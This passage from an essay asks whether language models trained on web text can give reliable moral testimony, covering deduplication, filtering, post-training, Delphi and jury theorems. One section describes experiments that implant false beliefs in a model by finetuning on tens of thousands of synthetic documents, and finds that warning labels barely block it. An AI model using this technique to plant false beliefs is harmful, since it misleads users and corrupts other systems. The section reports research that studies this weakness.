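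Even perfect removal of duplicates would not turn a count of texts into a count of people. If a thousand people sincerely posted the same pledge to give up meat, only one copy would remain, while fifty differently worded posts by a single campaigner would all stay. Developers may then reintroduce repetition on purpose. *Olmo 3* and *K2-V2* both describe removing duplicates partly so that developers can later choose which documents to repeat, and in *Olmo 3* they repeat those they consider high in quality. A text's final weight in training therefore depends partly on how often people copied it, partly on how well a program recognised the copies, and partly on how developers judged its quality.

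### What filters remove and machines add

Developers also filter web text before training, which can make it less representative. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an active minority of users produces most web content, and people from Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic ("WEIRD") societies are over-represented in that minority. Quality filters that learn from Wikipedia and similar pages tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. These filters are less likely to keep writing by farm workers, who may know more than most people about how animals live and die.

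Other filters target hateful or sexual text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four of these, including a list of sexual words that triggers removal regardless of context. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Two students who reviewed a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This figure is not an error rate for a whole corpus, because there were only two reviewers and the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The bias still matters for moral testimony, because someone explaining why a sexual assault was wrong may need words that trigger removal.

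A growing share of the web has no human author in the ordinary sense. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages and corrects for the errors of AI detectors. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 32.8% among English-only pages and 17.0% among pages with no English.

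In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure. They find significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Their figure is probably lower partly because they count the pages that one detector flags and do not adjust for those it misses. But they too find such signs on more than a third of pages published after the release of ChatGPT.

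A machine-written page about eating meat may express an opinion that nobody reached by consulting their conscience. An earlier model produced it from the words of earlier writers, so those writers get counted again. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-generated and AI-assisted websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. It found no significant evidence that the spread of such text had made the web less accurate. Machine-written pages therefore seem to increase the number of texts faster than the range of opinions. The study measured tone in general, so it leaves open whether these pages also contain less moral condemnation than people would have written.

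### One model, several moral outlooks

The split of 70 to 30 is an average over the whole corpus, but the model predicts each word from the text before it. Suppose 20 of the 100 texts come from vegan websites, and 19 of those call eating meat wrong, as do 11 of the other 80. The total is still 30, but the best prediction for "wrong" is 0.95 after a passage that reads like a vegan website and about 0.14 after other passages. A model that uses this difference has an average loss of 0.36 nats per answer instead of 0.61, so training produces models that use it. The overall figure of 0.30 is the best prediction only when the earlier text gives no information about which answer follows.

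The same model can therefore express several moral outlooks. *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons 2022) tested this ability in early models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families. It used moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that groups people's moral concerns under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five. For each of 3,000 scenarios, Simmons asked the models to explain, as a liberal and as a conservative, why the act was moral and why it was immoral, which made 12,000 prompts. Simmons then used three dictionaries to count the moral vocabulary in the answers. In 49 of the 60 combinations of model, dictionary and moral foundation, the vocabulary shifted between liberal and conservative answers in the direction the theory predicts. The other 11 shifts were all smaller than one percentage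 point.

Because Simmons's prompts fixed the verdict in advance, the experiment shows that models can imitate how each camp talks, but not that they reach each camp's conclusions. In the more recent *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models, some before and some after post-training. Each of the five concerns corresponds to its own direction in this activity, which is the pattern of numbers a model computes as it processes text. The structure already appears in pretraining, and post-training changes parts of it. Strengthening one of these directions shifted the model's moral judgments predictably. So the outlooks differ in more than vocabulary, and pretraining does not blend them into a single average morality.

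A system has a moral belief only if that belief holds across questions and tasks. A pretrained model that continues a vegan pamphlet with "wrong" and a barbecue recipe with "delicious" does not meet that standard for either view of eating meat. It comes much closer to believing that torturing an animal for amusement is wrong, since almost every kind of writer condemns that, and only a context such as a villain's monologue produces the opposite judgment.

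### From a split to a flat verdict

When a user asks whether eating meat is wrong, the system has to turn its probabilities into particular words, and developers can set how it chooses them. One method draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Asked 100 times, a model with a 70/30 split in favor of "permissible" would then give that answer about 70 times. Another method always picks the most likely word, so the same model would answer "permissible" all 100 times.

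Under the second method, a split of 70 to 30 produces the same answers as a split of 99 to 1, so a user cannot tell a contested claim from an agreed one. Small changes in the corpus can also have large effects. In the duplication example, fifty copies of one text raised the probability of "wrong" from 0.30 to 0.53, which is enough to change every answer from "permissible" to "wrong".

This information is not always lost. Many people who write about eating meat call the question controversial, and the system will too if that is the most likely reply. But pretraining gives the system only an estimate of how often texts say each thing. If it replies simply that "eating meat is permissible", the rule for choosing words has turned that estimate into a verdict, regardless of whether a majority of that size is likely to be right.

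### Default collapse

Post-training then changes the probabilities themselves. In a common method, people or other AI systems judge which of two answers is better, developers turn the judgments into a reward score, and training raises the average reward while limiting how far the model drifts from its pretrained state. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the mathematics. For two possible answers, the best solution is:

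new odds = old odds × exp(βΔ)

Δ is the difference in reward between the answers, and β is larger when training does less to keep the model close to its pretrained state. Suppose the pretrained model has odds of 70 to 30 for "permissible", "permissible" earns slightly more reward, and βΔ equals 3. The odds grow by a factor of about 20, which raises the probability of "permissible" from 70% to 98%. If "wrong" earns slightly more reward instead, the same factor raises its probability from 30% to 90%. Post-training can therefore amplify the majority in a corpus or overturn it. A small difference in reward is enough if β is large, and that difference may reflect only a slight majority among the people who judged the answers.

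Dierking and colleagues tested the effect with questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) towards one side or the other. With the simplest training method, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions before finishing one pass through the training data. They did so even on questions about work and family, which the training had left out. The researchers call this "default collapse", meaning that in ordinary use the model's answers concentrate on one perspective and rarely express the others.

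With more training, the models also lost much of their ability to answer from the opposing side when prompted to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer belonged to which perspective. After a little training on identifying the perspectives, the Llama models went from almost no success to over 90% at both identifying perspectives and answering from the opposing side, though they still mostly answered from one side by default.

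The researchers deliberately made the training one-sided, and they do not present their models as typical of commercial ones, whose post-training combines many aims. The experiment shows what pressure in one direction can do, but not how much such pressure has shaped any particular chatbot. Strong pressure may give a system a stable belief about eating meat that it lacked after pretraining, but that belief comes largely from the people who set the reward.

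As a remedy, Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer specify how often each perspective should appear and that training keep the answers close to that target. In two small tests, this method moved the spread of views closer to the target. But someone still has to choose the proportions, and the frequencies in the corpus are a doubtful guide because it is full of copies, filtered text and machine-written pages.

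### Delphi

Delphi was an early project that openly tried to build a moral adviser from the judgments of a crowd. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training this language model on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. A user typed in an act, and Delphi returned a short verdict. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On situations it had not seen, Delphi judged correctly 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a general model trained on web text. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to teach AI systems morality explicitly.

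Delphi's verdict counted as "correct" if it matched the one in the collection, so the 92.8% measures agreement with a crowd. Jiang and colleagues describe the aim as predicting people's ethical judgments. They compare the method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to find patterns in the moral opinions of many people. Rawls later added that moral theory must sometimes overrule widely held beliefs, and Delphi had no step for doing this.

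Delphi's public demonstration received more than four million queries, and users soon found racist and sexist verdicts, which the team tried to prevent with updates. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports an objection from Talat and colleagues that an average of moral judgments often reflects the majority or the status quo and "is not inherently correct". This objection would have applied even if Delphi had always predicted its crowd's judgments correctly.

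The objection shows that 92.8% does not measure moral reliability, though it does not prove that the average is worthless as evidence. It also shows that Delphi's output did not match its aim, which was to predict what people would say. Such a prediction should read "most of the people asked would call this wrong", but Delphi answered "It's wrong", which sounds like testimony about the act itself.

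Fraser and colleagues also examined whose moral views Delphi averages. On standard morality questionnaires, its answers placed care and fairness highest, and personal autonomy above both community and religion, a pattern typical of younger Americans. Its answers agreed with every item on giving equal weight to everybody's welfare and with none on harming some people for a greater good. The judgments used to train Delphi came from paid online workers. Where its five source datasets included information about the workers, they resembled American workers on Mechanical Turk, who tend to be younger, better educated, poorer and more often white than the country as a whole.

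Other researchers later used Delphi as a component, for example to steer game-playing programs towards acceptable behaviour and to detect unsafe remarks in conversation. General chatbots, which have no separate moral textbook of this kind, have replaced it as an adviser. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dillion and others in which people rated language models' moral advice as comparable to that of professional ethicists, or even better. Like Delphi's accuracy, such ratings measure whether an audience approves. Crowds still play a part in training, since the judgments of paid annotators often set the rewards in post-training. Fraser and colleagues could describe Delphi's crowd in outline, but no one can do even that for most of the writers in a web corpus.

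### Whose morality

Language gives a rough idea of who those writers are. Visokay and colleagues report that English appears, alone or with another language, on about 61% of the usable pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot. A Jain grandmother in Gujarat who regards eating meat as violence but has never posted anything online contributes nothing to the model's estimate, however many people share her view.

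To look for the effect of such gaps, researchers have asked models about moral opinion around the world. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. The team asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate a series of moral statements from one to five. They asked each question ten times, collecting 103,680 responses, and ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google.

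The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates differed most from the survey answers in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The team then surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and prompted the models in the local languages, including Arabic and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

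The finding concerns models' estimates of what other people think, rather than what the models themselves call right or wrong. It is still relevant because a system with a distorted picture of what people believe is likely to weigh their testimony badly. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, attributes the pattern both to cultural biases in the training data and to the way developers adjust models for use as chatbots. The survey participants answered online, so they may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than others in their countries. The GPT models in the study are also old by the standards of late 2026.

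Newer models seem to match human survey answers better overall. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the judgments of many older or smaller models had almost no correlation with these answers, or a negative one. Advanced models with post-training matched them much better, though the match was still closest for WEIRD nations. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) reports a similar result for 20 models, using survey data on 19 moral topics from 55 countries and on eight topics from 39. The best models came close to the survey answers overall, but agreement was consistently higher for Western regions than for the rest of the world.

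## Whether training separates reliable from unreliable writers

The training loss gives equal weight to the words of careful and careless writers. Ruth, by contrast, believes Owen about the puppy and discounts a colleague who exaggerates everything. Both theories of testimony need a hearer who can tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones, either to find reasons for trust or to notice reasons for doubt. A system without the writers' names may still have source cues, features of a text such as its site, style or label that could indicate how reliable it is.

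Models pick up such cues, since they predict different verdicts on meat after a vegan pamphlet than after a barbecue recipe. But a model could predict what each kind of writer will say without treating one as more reliable, just as Ruth could imitate her colleague without trusting him. Training separates reliable from unreliable writers only if a cue changes how far the model later treats a text's claims as true in other contexts. Researchers have tested this with invented names for famous people, false claims about baking and physics, and algebra problems. None of these experiments is about ethics, so any conclusion about moral beliefs is an inference.

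### Learning to trust a tag

An early test came from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on texts that gave famous people made-up names. Some texts were definitions, for example that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers that used the made-up name, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the second never did, so one of them might identify "abc" as Socrates when the answers had abc living in the United Kingdom.

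In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new names, some with the first tag and some with the second, without the questions. When they then tested it on questions about the new names, it answered better if the definition had carried the first tag. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions and was greater in larger models. Because the tags were random strings, the model could have learned what they indicated only from the first stage. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well.

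This is the best evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to absorb more from one source than from another. In the experiment, however, a source counts as "reliable" if its statements help predict the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia article, which is probably more useful than a post on the message board 4chan for predicting what other people write.

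For facts, usefulness of this kind often goes with truth. An encyclopedia that gives the right date for a battle will agree with most other texts that mention the date, because they all describe the same event. Moral texts, however, can agree because their authors share a prejudice. In a corpus from a slave-owning society, a newspaper that defended slavery would help a model predict the sermons, laws and private letters of the time much more than an abolitionist's pamphlet would, so the newspaper would be the reliable source by the experiment's standard. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread conspiracy theories, common misunderstandings and dominant social biases could mislead a model because so much other text seems to support them.

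The experiment is also limited by its artificial data, and the researchers found no conclusive explanation for the effect. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on names with a false definition than on names with no definition, so it had not learned to ignore a tag that was always wrong.

The researchers also gave some definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked it directly whom a made-up name stood for, it did better on these definitions than on those with the tag that had always marked correct definitions. They could not explain this, and the result reversed when they combined the two stages into one. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, and so did not discount an unfamiliar one.

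### Documents labelled as false

A model can learn what a tag means only from the tag's track record, but a writer can say outright that a claim is false, as in a refutation or a retraction. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on such text learns the warning along with the claim.

The researchers used 24 false claims, ranging from the plausible (a golfer turned down a rival league) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each one, another AI model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

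Their test of belief is close to the one this report uses for moral beliefs. They checked whether the model relied on the claim in other tasks and kept to it when challenged. For example, after training a model on documents that gave 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes (it is about 350°F), they had it program a smart oven. Most of the plausible claims passed these tests. The absurd ones were more fragile. A model might use the false law of gravity to solve a physics problem, then call it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

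In one variation, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and that somebody had inserted it to make language models believe something false. In another, they added a longer preamble that identified which parts were false. These warnings weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. Yet when shown a labelled document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily found the warning and identified the document as false. The model could interpret the label, but either it did not do so during training or doing so made little difference to what it learned.

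It is unclear why a random tag should work better than a plain warning, but a difference between the two experiments may explain it. Answers elsewhere in the training text contradicted the definitions marked with the second tag, so relying on those definitions made the model's predictions worse. Nothing similar happened with the labelled documents. A model that reads the warning still has to predict that the next number is 450, and learning to do this lowers its loss.

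A different instruction did prevent belief when Slocum and colleagues rewrote the material as conversations. Each conversation began with a notice that a set of facts was false and that the model must pretend they were true. When the researchers later removed the notice and asked ordinary questions, the model did not believe the claims. With documents instead of conversations, the instruction to pretend reduced belief considerably but did not always prevent it. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but did not change its ordinary truthful answers.

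If moral claims behave the same way, a villain's speech in praise of cruelty may do less harm than a newspaper's careful refutation of him, because the novel presents his opinion as part of a performance and the newspaper repeats it with a warning attached. The warning would also help least where it is most needed. A model that already treats torturing an animal for amusement as wrong would probably handle a labelled defence of it like the absurd claims about gravity. But "eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat is permissible" are both plausible in the relevant sense, so a label on either might have little effect.

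Other signs of credibility also made little difference. The researchers rewrote the documents to mention real people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model believed the claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some of the tests, but it also made the documents vaguer. Belief depended more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. This suggests that a campaigner who often repeats a simple message would influence a model more than a professor of ethics would by mentioning their title.

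In a real corpus, a false claim appears alongside text that denies it, whereas these models were trained on tens of thousands of documents that all agreed with one another. The researchers also introduced the claims to models that were already trained, so their results may not apply to initial training. They say they did not study moral or other normative beliefs.

### Scattered errors and systematic ones

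False claims in a corpus are rarely labelled as false. Training might still favour the truth if errors were harder to predict, because people who are wrong disagree with one another more than people who are right do. Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics.

Each of the 5,000 problems in the main corpus appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so correct and incorrect solutions were equally common. In one version of the corpus, the errors followed no pattern. For example, a problem whose answer was 2x + 15 might appear with 2x + 11. In the other version, all the errors for each type of problem came from a single false rule. For example, the rule might be to expand a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac.

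Krestnikov's measure is the probability that the model gives to the correct solution, as a share of what it gives to the correct solution and all the wrong ones that the error-making program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only matches the frequencies in its corpus scores 50%. Researchers more often compare the correct solution with one wrong solution, which can suggest a preference where there is none. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.50 and divides the other 0.50 equally among ten possible errors. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as any single error, but its share of the total probability is 50%, which correctly indicates no preference.

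A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0% share against scattered errors on the main corpus, and 59.4% on a second corpus. The main-corpus figure would have been 77.6% if the correct solution had been compared only with the error that had appeared. Three smaller models scored below 50% on the main corpus, partly because they assigned probability to answers that had never occurred.

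None of the four models preferred the correct solution to one that followed the false rule. The correct solution's share ranged from 43.5% in the smallest model to 48.8% in the largest. These figures do not show a preference for falsehood, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. When Krestnikov counted only problems with solutions of equal length, the share in the largest model was 49.3%. Further runs with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, tested on new problems, showed the same contrast, with shares of about 55% to 57% against scattered errors and 49% to 51% against the false rule.

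Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from an earlier version of the work. The first was that a false system does worse against the truth the more complicated it is, which was the main evidence that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. The apparent effect came from comparing the correct answer with one error at a time. The others were that models score below chance against systematic errors, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. Compression remains in the title, but Krestnikov now treats it as the idea behind the experiments, not as a finding. Being systematic also does not always protect an error. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem, the largest of the four models preferred the correct solution 55.6% of the time, and this exception is unexplained.

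Rival moral traditions look more like the false rule than like the scattered errors. Someone who believes that animals exist for human use can derive verdicts on farming, hunting and leather from that belief, and so can someone who believes that suffering matters equally whoever feels it. If Krestnikov's result carries over to ethics, training might discount a troll whose opinions follow no pattern, but it would not favour either tradition for being true. Which tradition the model favoured would depend largely on their shares of the text. In the mathematical corpora, when systematic errors outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, the model preferred the error in 72% of comparisons, and at 80 to 20, in 90%.

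The same reasoning raises a problem for moral truths that follow no simple pattern. Moral particularists hold that no set of general principles settles which acts are right. If that is true, correct verdicts would be harder to predict than those of a simple but mistaken theory, and training might favour the theory.

Krestnikov leaves open how models treat competing systems of belief in the real world and makes no claims about commercial models. There is also reason to think that ethical writing contains more evidence for training to use than this algebra did. The algebra had no exchanges between the true and false rules, whereas vegans and farmers reply to each other, appeal to cases on which they agree, and sometimes concede a point. A corpus therefore contains evidence that a view about meat fits badly with other things its defenders accept, such as that torturing an animal for amusement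 is wrong because of what the animal suffers. These experiments do not show whether a model uses that evidence to favour one tradition or only learns how the argument usually goes.

### Weighing sources in a prompt

A trained system can also judge sources whose claims appear in its prompt. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, studied how six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, use an informant's track record. The prompt described two people in a fictional village who forecast the river's level every week, and included a 20-week log in which one was right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely various claims were when one informant or the other endorsed them.

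All six models used the log, giving a new river forecast between 15.5 and 41.1 points more when it came from the better forecaster. Guan also tested eight pairs of claims about the hidden causes of events in the village. For example, an informant might blame a recurring fever on conditions in the goat pens or on spirits from the burial ground. Five of the six models also favored the better forecaster's claims about natural causes, by 18 to 30 points, but favored those about spiritual causes by less than 6. The sixth, a Llama model, used the record for little besides new forecasts.

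The spiritual claims had started close to zero, so perhaps no endorsement could have raised them much. To check this, Guan asked the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where people believe in spirits, which made the spiritual claims much more plausible. The gap remained in four of the five models, though it was smaller in one of those four, and it disappeared in the fifth. This version used only eight pairs of claims and one response to each prompt, so the differences between models are uncertain. Still, several of the models seem to take into account what a record is evidence of, as Ruth does when she trusts Owen about his pets but not about politics.

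Nobody can check moral claims against outcomes, just as nobody can check claims about spirits. A model that applies a writer's good record only to matters of the same kind would give a writer who is careful about dates little extra credit on the ethics of eating meat. That seems right, since careful historians disagree about meat as much as other people do. But the model would then have no track record to use on moral questions. Guan did not test moral claims, so this too is an inference.

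Models judged sources less well in other prompting experiments. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information. The models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim was enough to reverse the preference. According to *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), a source's popularity changed models' answers slightly more than its reliability did, though both effects were weak. Newer and larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling good sources from bad.

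Models do not always use a source's accuracy rate correctly, even when the prompt states it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model followed a misleading source far more when the prompt called it 90% reliable than when the prompt called it 20% reliable (58.6% against 1.3%), but a Qwen model followed the source at similar rates in both cases. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved substantially towards a source's answer even when the prompt said the source was 0% accurate, which is a reason to rule that answer out.

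Models can therefore weigh sources in a prompt, though unevenly, but this doesn't show that they do so in training. In Guan's experiment, the log and the claim were in the same prompt, so the model could compare them before it answered. In a corpus, the evidence that a writer is unreliable may be in one document and the claim in another, and each updates the weights when the model is trained on it. The labelled documents are harder to reconcile with the view that training separates reliable from unreliable writers, because the warning and the claim were in the same document.

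A system might still use its better judgement afterwards to review what it has absorbed. Slocum and colleagues also tested this by telling their models that recent training had included something false and instructing them to answer from common sense and first principles. For most of the claims, belief fell only slightly. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason had almost no effect, and the model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most about one case in ten. Current models may have had little training in questioning their own beliefs. They also have little information to base a review on. Ruth can ask herself where she heard something and whether that person was joking, but a system that has kept a claim without its source cannot.

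### Inherited corrections

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives a theory of what training keeps and what it loses. An output is "answerable" to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces, or whether people go on accepting it. Reynolds distinguishes live from derivative answerability. With live answerability, a new mismatch can still change the system's output, as when a program runs its own code and gets an error message. A system has derivative answerability when it inherits the effects of corrections that people made before its training ended.

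The word "fever" shows how corrections build up. Doctors have revised their thermometers, their thresholds and their estimates of normal body temperature, using each to correct the others. A language model learns the result from medical text, although it has never used a thermometer. If a new measurement later showed that the threshold was wrong, a model that couldn't look things up would keep giving the old figure.

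Derivative answerability requires that the corrections were aimed at the facts in question and that their effects survive corpus selection and training. Training on human text is not enough. Reynolds points out that propaganda can leave patterns as lasting as those of a scientific literature. Propagandists also revise what they write, but to suit an audience or a party line.

Reynolds predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than its particulars, such as who said something, where it came from, and what later defeated it. A model may write fluently in the style of a scholarly field but invent the references. The paper proposes tests of its theory but reports no results from real systems. The results with labelled documents fit the prediction well, since the models absorbed plausible claims and the warnings made little difference.

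Reynolds is mainly concerned with empirical facts, and extending the theory to ethics requires an account of what a moral correction is. Suppose Hazel, the long-standing member of the animal-welfare forum, wrote in 2012 that fishing for sport is harmless fun. In 2019 she withdrew the post after reading research on pain in fish, and other members gradually followed her. A model trained on the forum could pick up the effect of her change of mind by learning that the forum's recent posts condemn sport fishing. But it could easily fail to learn that her later post withdrew the earlier one, which would then still count in favour of sport fishing.

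The condition about the target is harder to meet in ethics than in medicine. Hazel might have changed her mind because of the research, or because she noticed that other members had begun to shun anglers. The later posts could read the same either way, but the system learns a correction in the first case and the forum's disapproval in the second.

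## When agreement among many writers is evidence

A system that cannot tell careful writers from careless ones might still learn something from how many of them agree. Ruth may dismiss one unreliable acquaintance's claim that a café has closed, but she should probably believe it if ten equally unreliable acquaintances who have never met each other all tell her so. A corpus has far more than ten writers, so perhaps their numbers make up for what the system cannot find out about each of them.

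### Lewis's witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic statement of this idea in 1946. He imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts. Each report is weak evidence on its own. But a lying or confused witness could tell any of a very large number of stories, so several of them would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance. The most likely explanation of their agreement is that the story is true.

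Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of ten writers is 1.5 times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. One assertion moves the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If the writers are independent, each further assertion multiplies the odds by 1.5 again:

odds after ten writers = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

Ten independent assertions raise the probability to about 98%. If nine of the ten writers merely copied the first, it stays at 60%, where the first assertion left it. The starting point also matters, since a claim that began at 1% would reach only 37% after ten independent assertions.

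Agreement supports a moral verdict less than it supports one of Lewis's stories, because there are fewer ways for a verdict to be wrong. Imagine witnesses who know the truth one time in ten and otherwise pick at random. If there are a thousand equally likely stories, a story that two witnesses agree on is about 93% likely to be true. If the only answers are "wrong" and "permissible", an answer that two witnesses agree on is only 60% likely to be true, because guessers often agree by luck. About twenty witnesses would all have to agree to reach 98%.

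Lewis insisted that each witness must have some credibility to begin with, but Laurence BonJour argued that independent agreement could justify a belief even if each report was worthless on its own. Erik Olsson later proved that Lewis was right, given the usual definitions. A report that leaves the probability of a claim unchanged multiplies its odds by one, and so does any number of such reports together. Michael Huemer, who had published an early argument against BonJour, came to doubt those definitions and proposed others under which BonJour's position is at least consistent. But he did not show that, under the new definitions, agreement among worthless reports must support a claim.

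Agreement can also be evidence against a claim. If each of the ten writers is 1.5 times as likely to assert the claim when it is false as when it is true, the same arithmetic lowers its probability from 50% to 2%. More writers increase the effect of whatever tendency they have, so using their agreement to support a claim requires some reason to think that they tend towards the truth.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

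Lewis's witnesses all agree, but most crowds do not. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, he assumed that:

- the question has two possible answers, one of which is correct however people vote;
- the group adopts the answer that most of its members choose;
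- every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half;
- whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.

Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), with the probability approaching 100%. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001, it is right about 99.9% of the time. But if each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further.

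For moral questions, even the first assumption is controversial, because some philosophers deny that moral verdicts can be correct. But the theorem needs only a standard that was in place before anyone voted, even one that a society constructed for itself. The assumption does exclude the view that an answer is correct because most people chose it, and on that view the majority's choice would not be evidence of anything.

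If the assumption of equal competence fails, adding people can make a majority less reliable. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time, and two others who are each right 55% of the time join her. A majority of the three is right only about 75% of the time, because the two newcomers can outvote her. A corpus in which a few writers have thought hard about animals and a great many have not may be in a similar position, unless training gives the few more weight.

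Few people believe that a very large majority cannot be wrong, and the encyclopedia treats this conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumptions behind it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) blame the assumption of independence, which they call "notoriously violated". When they replace it, they find that large crowds make mistakes but do better than small groups, which is more believable. Their result still requires voters to be right more often than not across the circumstances they might face.

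### Better or worse than chance

Nobody can score the writers of a corpus against a list of correct moral answers, so any evidence that they do better than chance has to be indirect.

A high rate of agreement among independent writers shows that they are far from guessing, but not whether they tend to be right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two independent writers who are each right with probability p will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². They agree 72% of the time if each is right five times in six, and also if each is wrong five times in six.

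A defender of the writers might argue that they do better than chance on cruelty because people know something about the subject. Most people have felt pain, have seen an animal struggle to escape it, and can imagine being in its place. They would do worse than chance only if the abilities that seem most relevant misled them. This is a sensible reason for some confidence, though it would not persuade someone who doubts that sympathy has anything to do with moral truth.

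History comes closer to a test of majority moral opinion, and the results are mixed at best. Most free people in ancient Greece and Rome took slavery for granted. Large majorities in many countries have thought that women should not vote and that gay people belonged in prison. Crowds in early modern Paris burned cats alive at midsummer for entertainment. Even if our own views have only another majority behind them, the ancient majority and the modern one cannot both be right about slavery, so at least one large and confident majority has been badly wrong.

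These majorities tended to go wrong where they gained by it and where the people harmed had little say in the discussion. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) gives a modern example of how interests distort conclusions. Among published reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Testimony about eating meat has a similar problem. Most writers in a corpus eat meat, and the animals they eat wrote none of it. This does not prove that eating meat is wrong, but it weakens any presumption that people who call it permissible do better than chance. In contrast, most writers have nothing to gain from either verdict on torturing an animal for amusement, although the Parisian crowds did, because they enjoyed watching it.

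### Followers and copies

Goldman uses two cases to cast doubt on judging a claim by how many people believe it. In one, a guru has followers who believe whatever the guru believes. In the other, a rumour spreads among people who have no access to the facts. Another follower, or another person repeating the rumour, gives a listener no further reason to believe the claim.

He explains this with the same kind of ratio as in Lewis's case. Once Ruth knows that X asserts a claim, Y's assertion of it should multiply her odds by:

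P(Y asserts it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y asserts it, given that X does and it is false)

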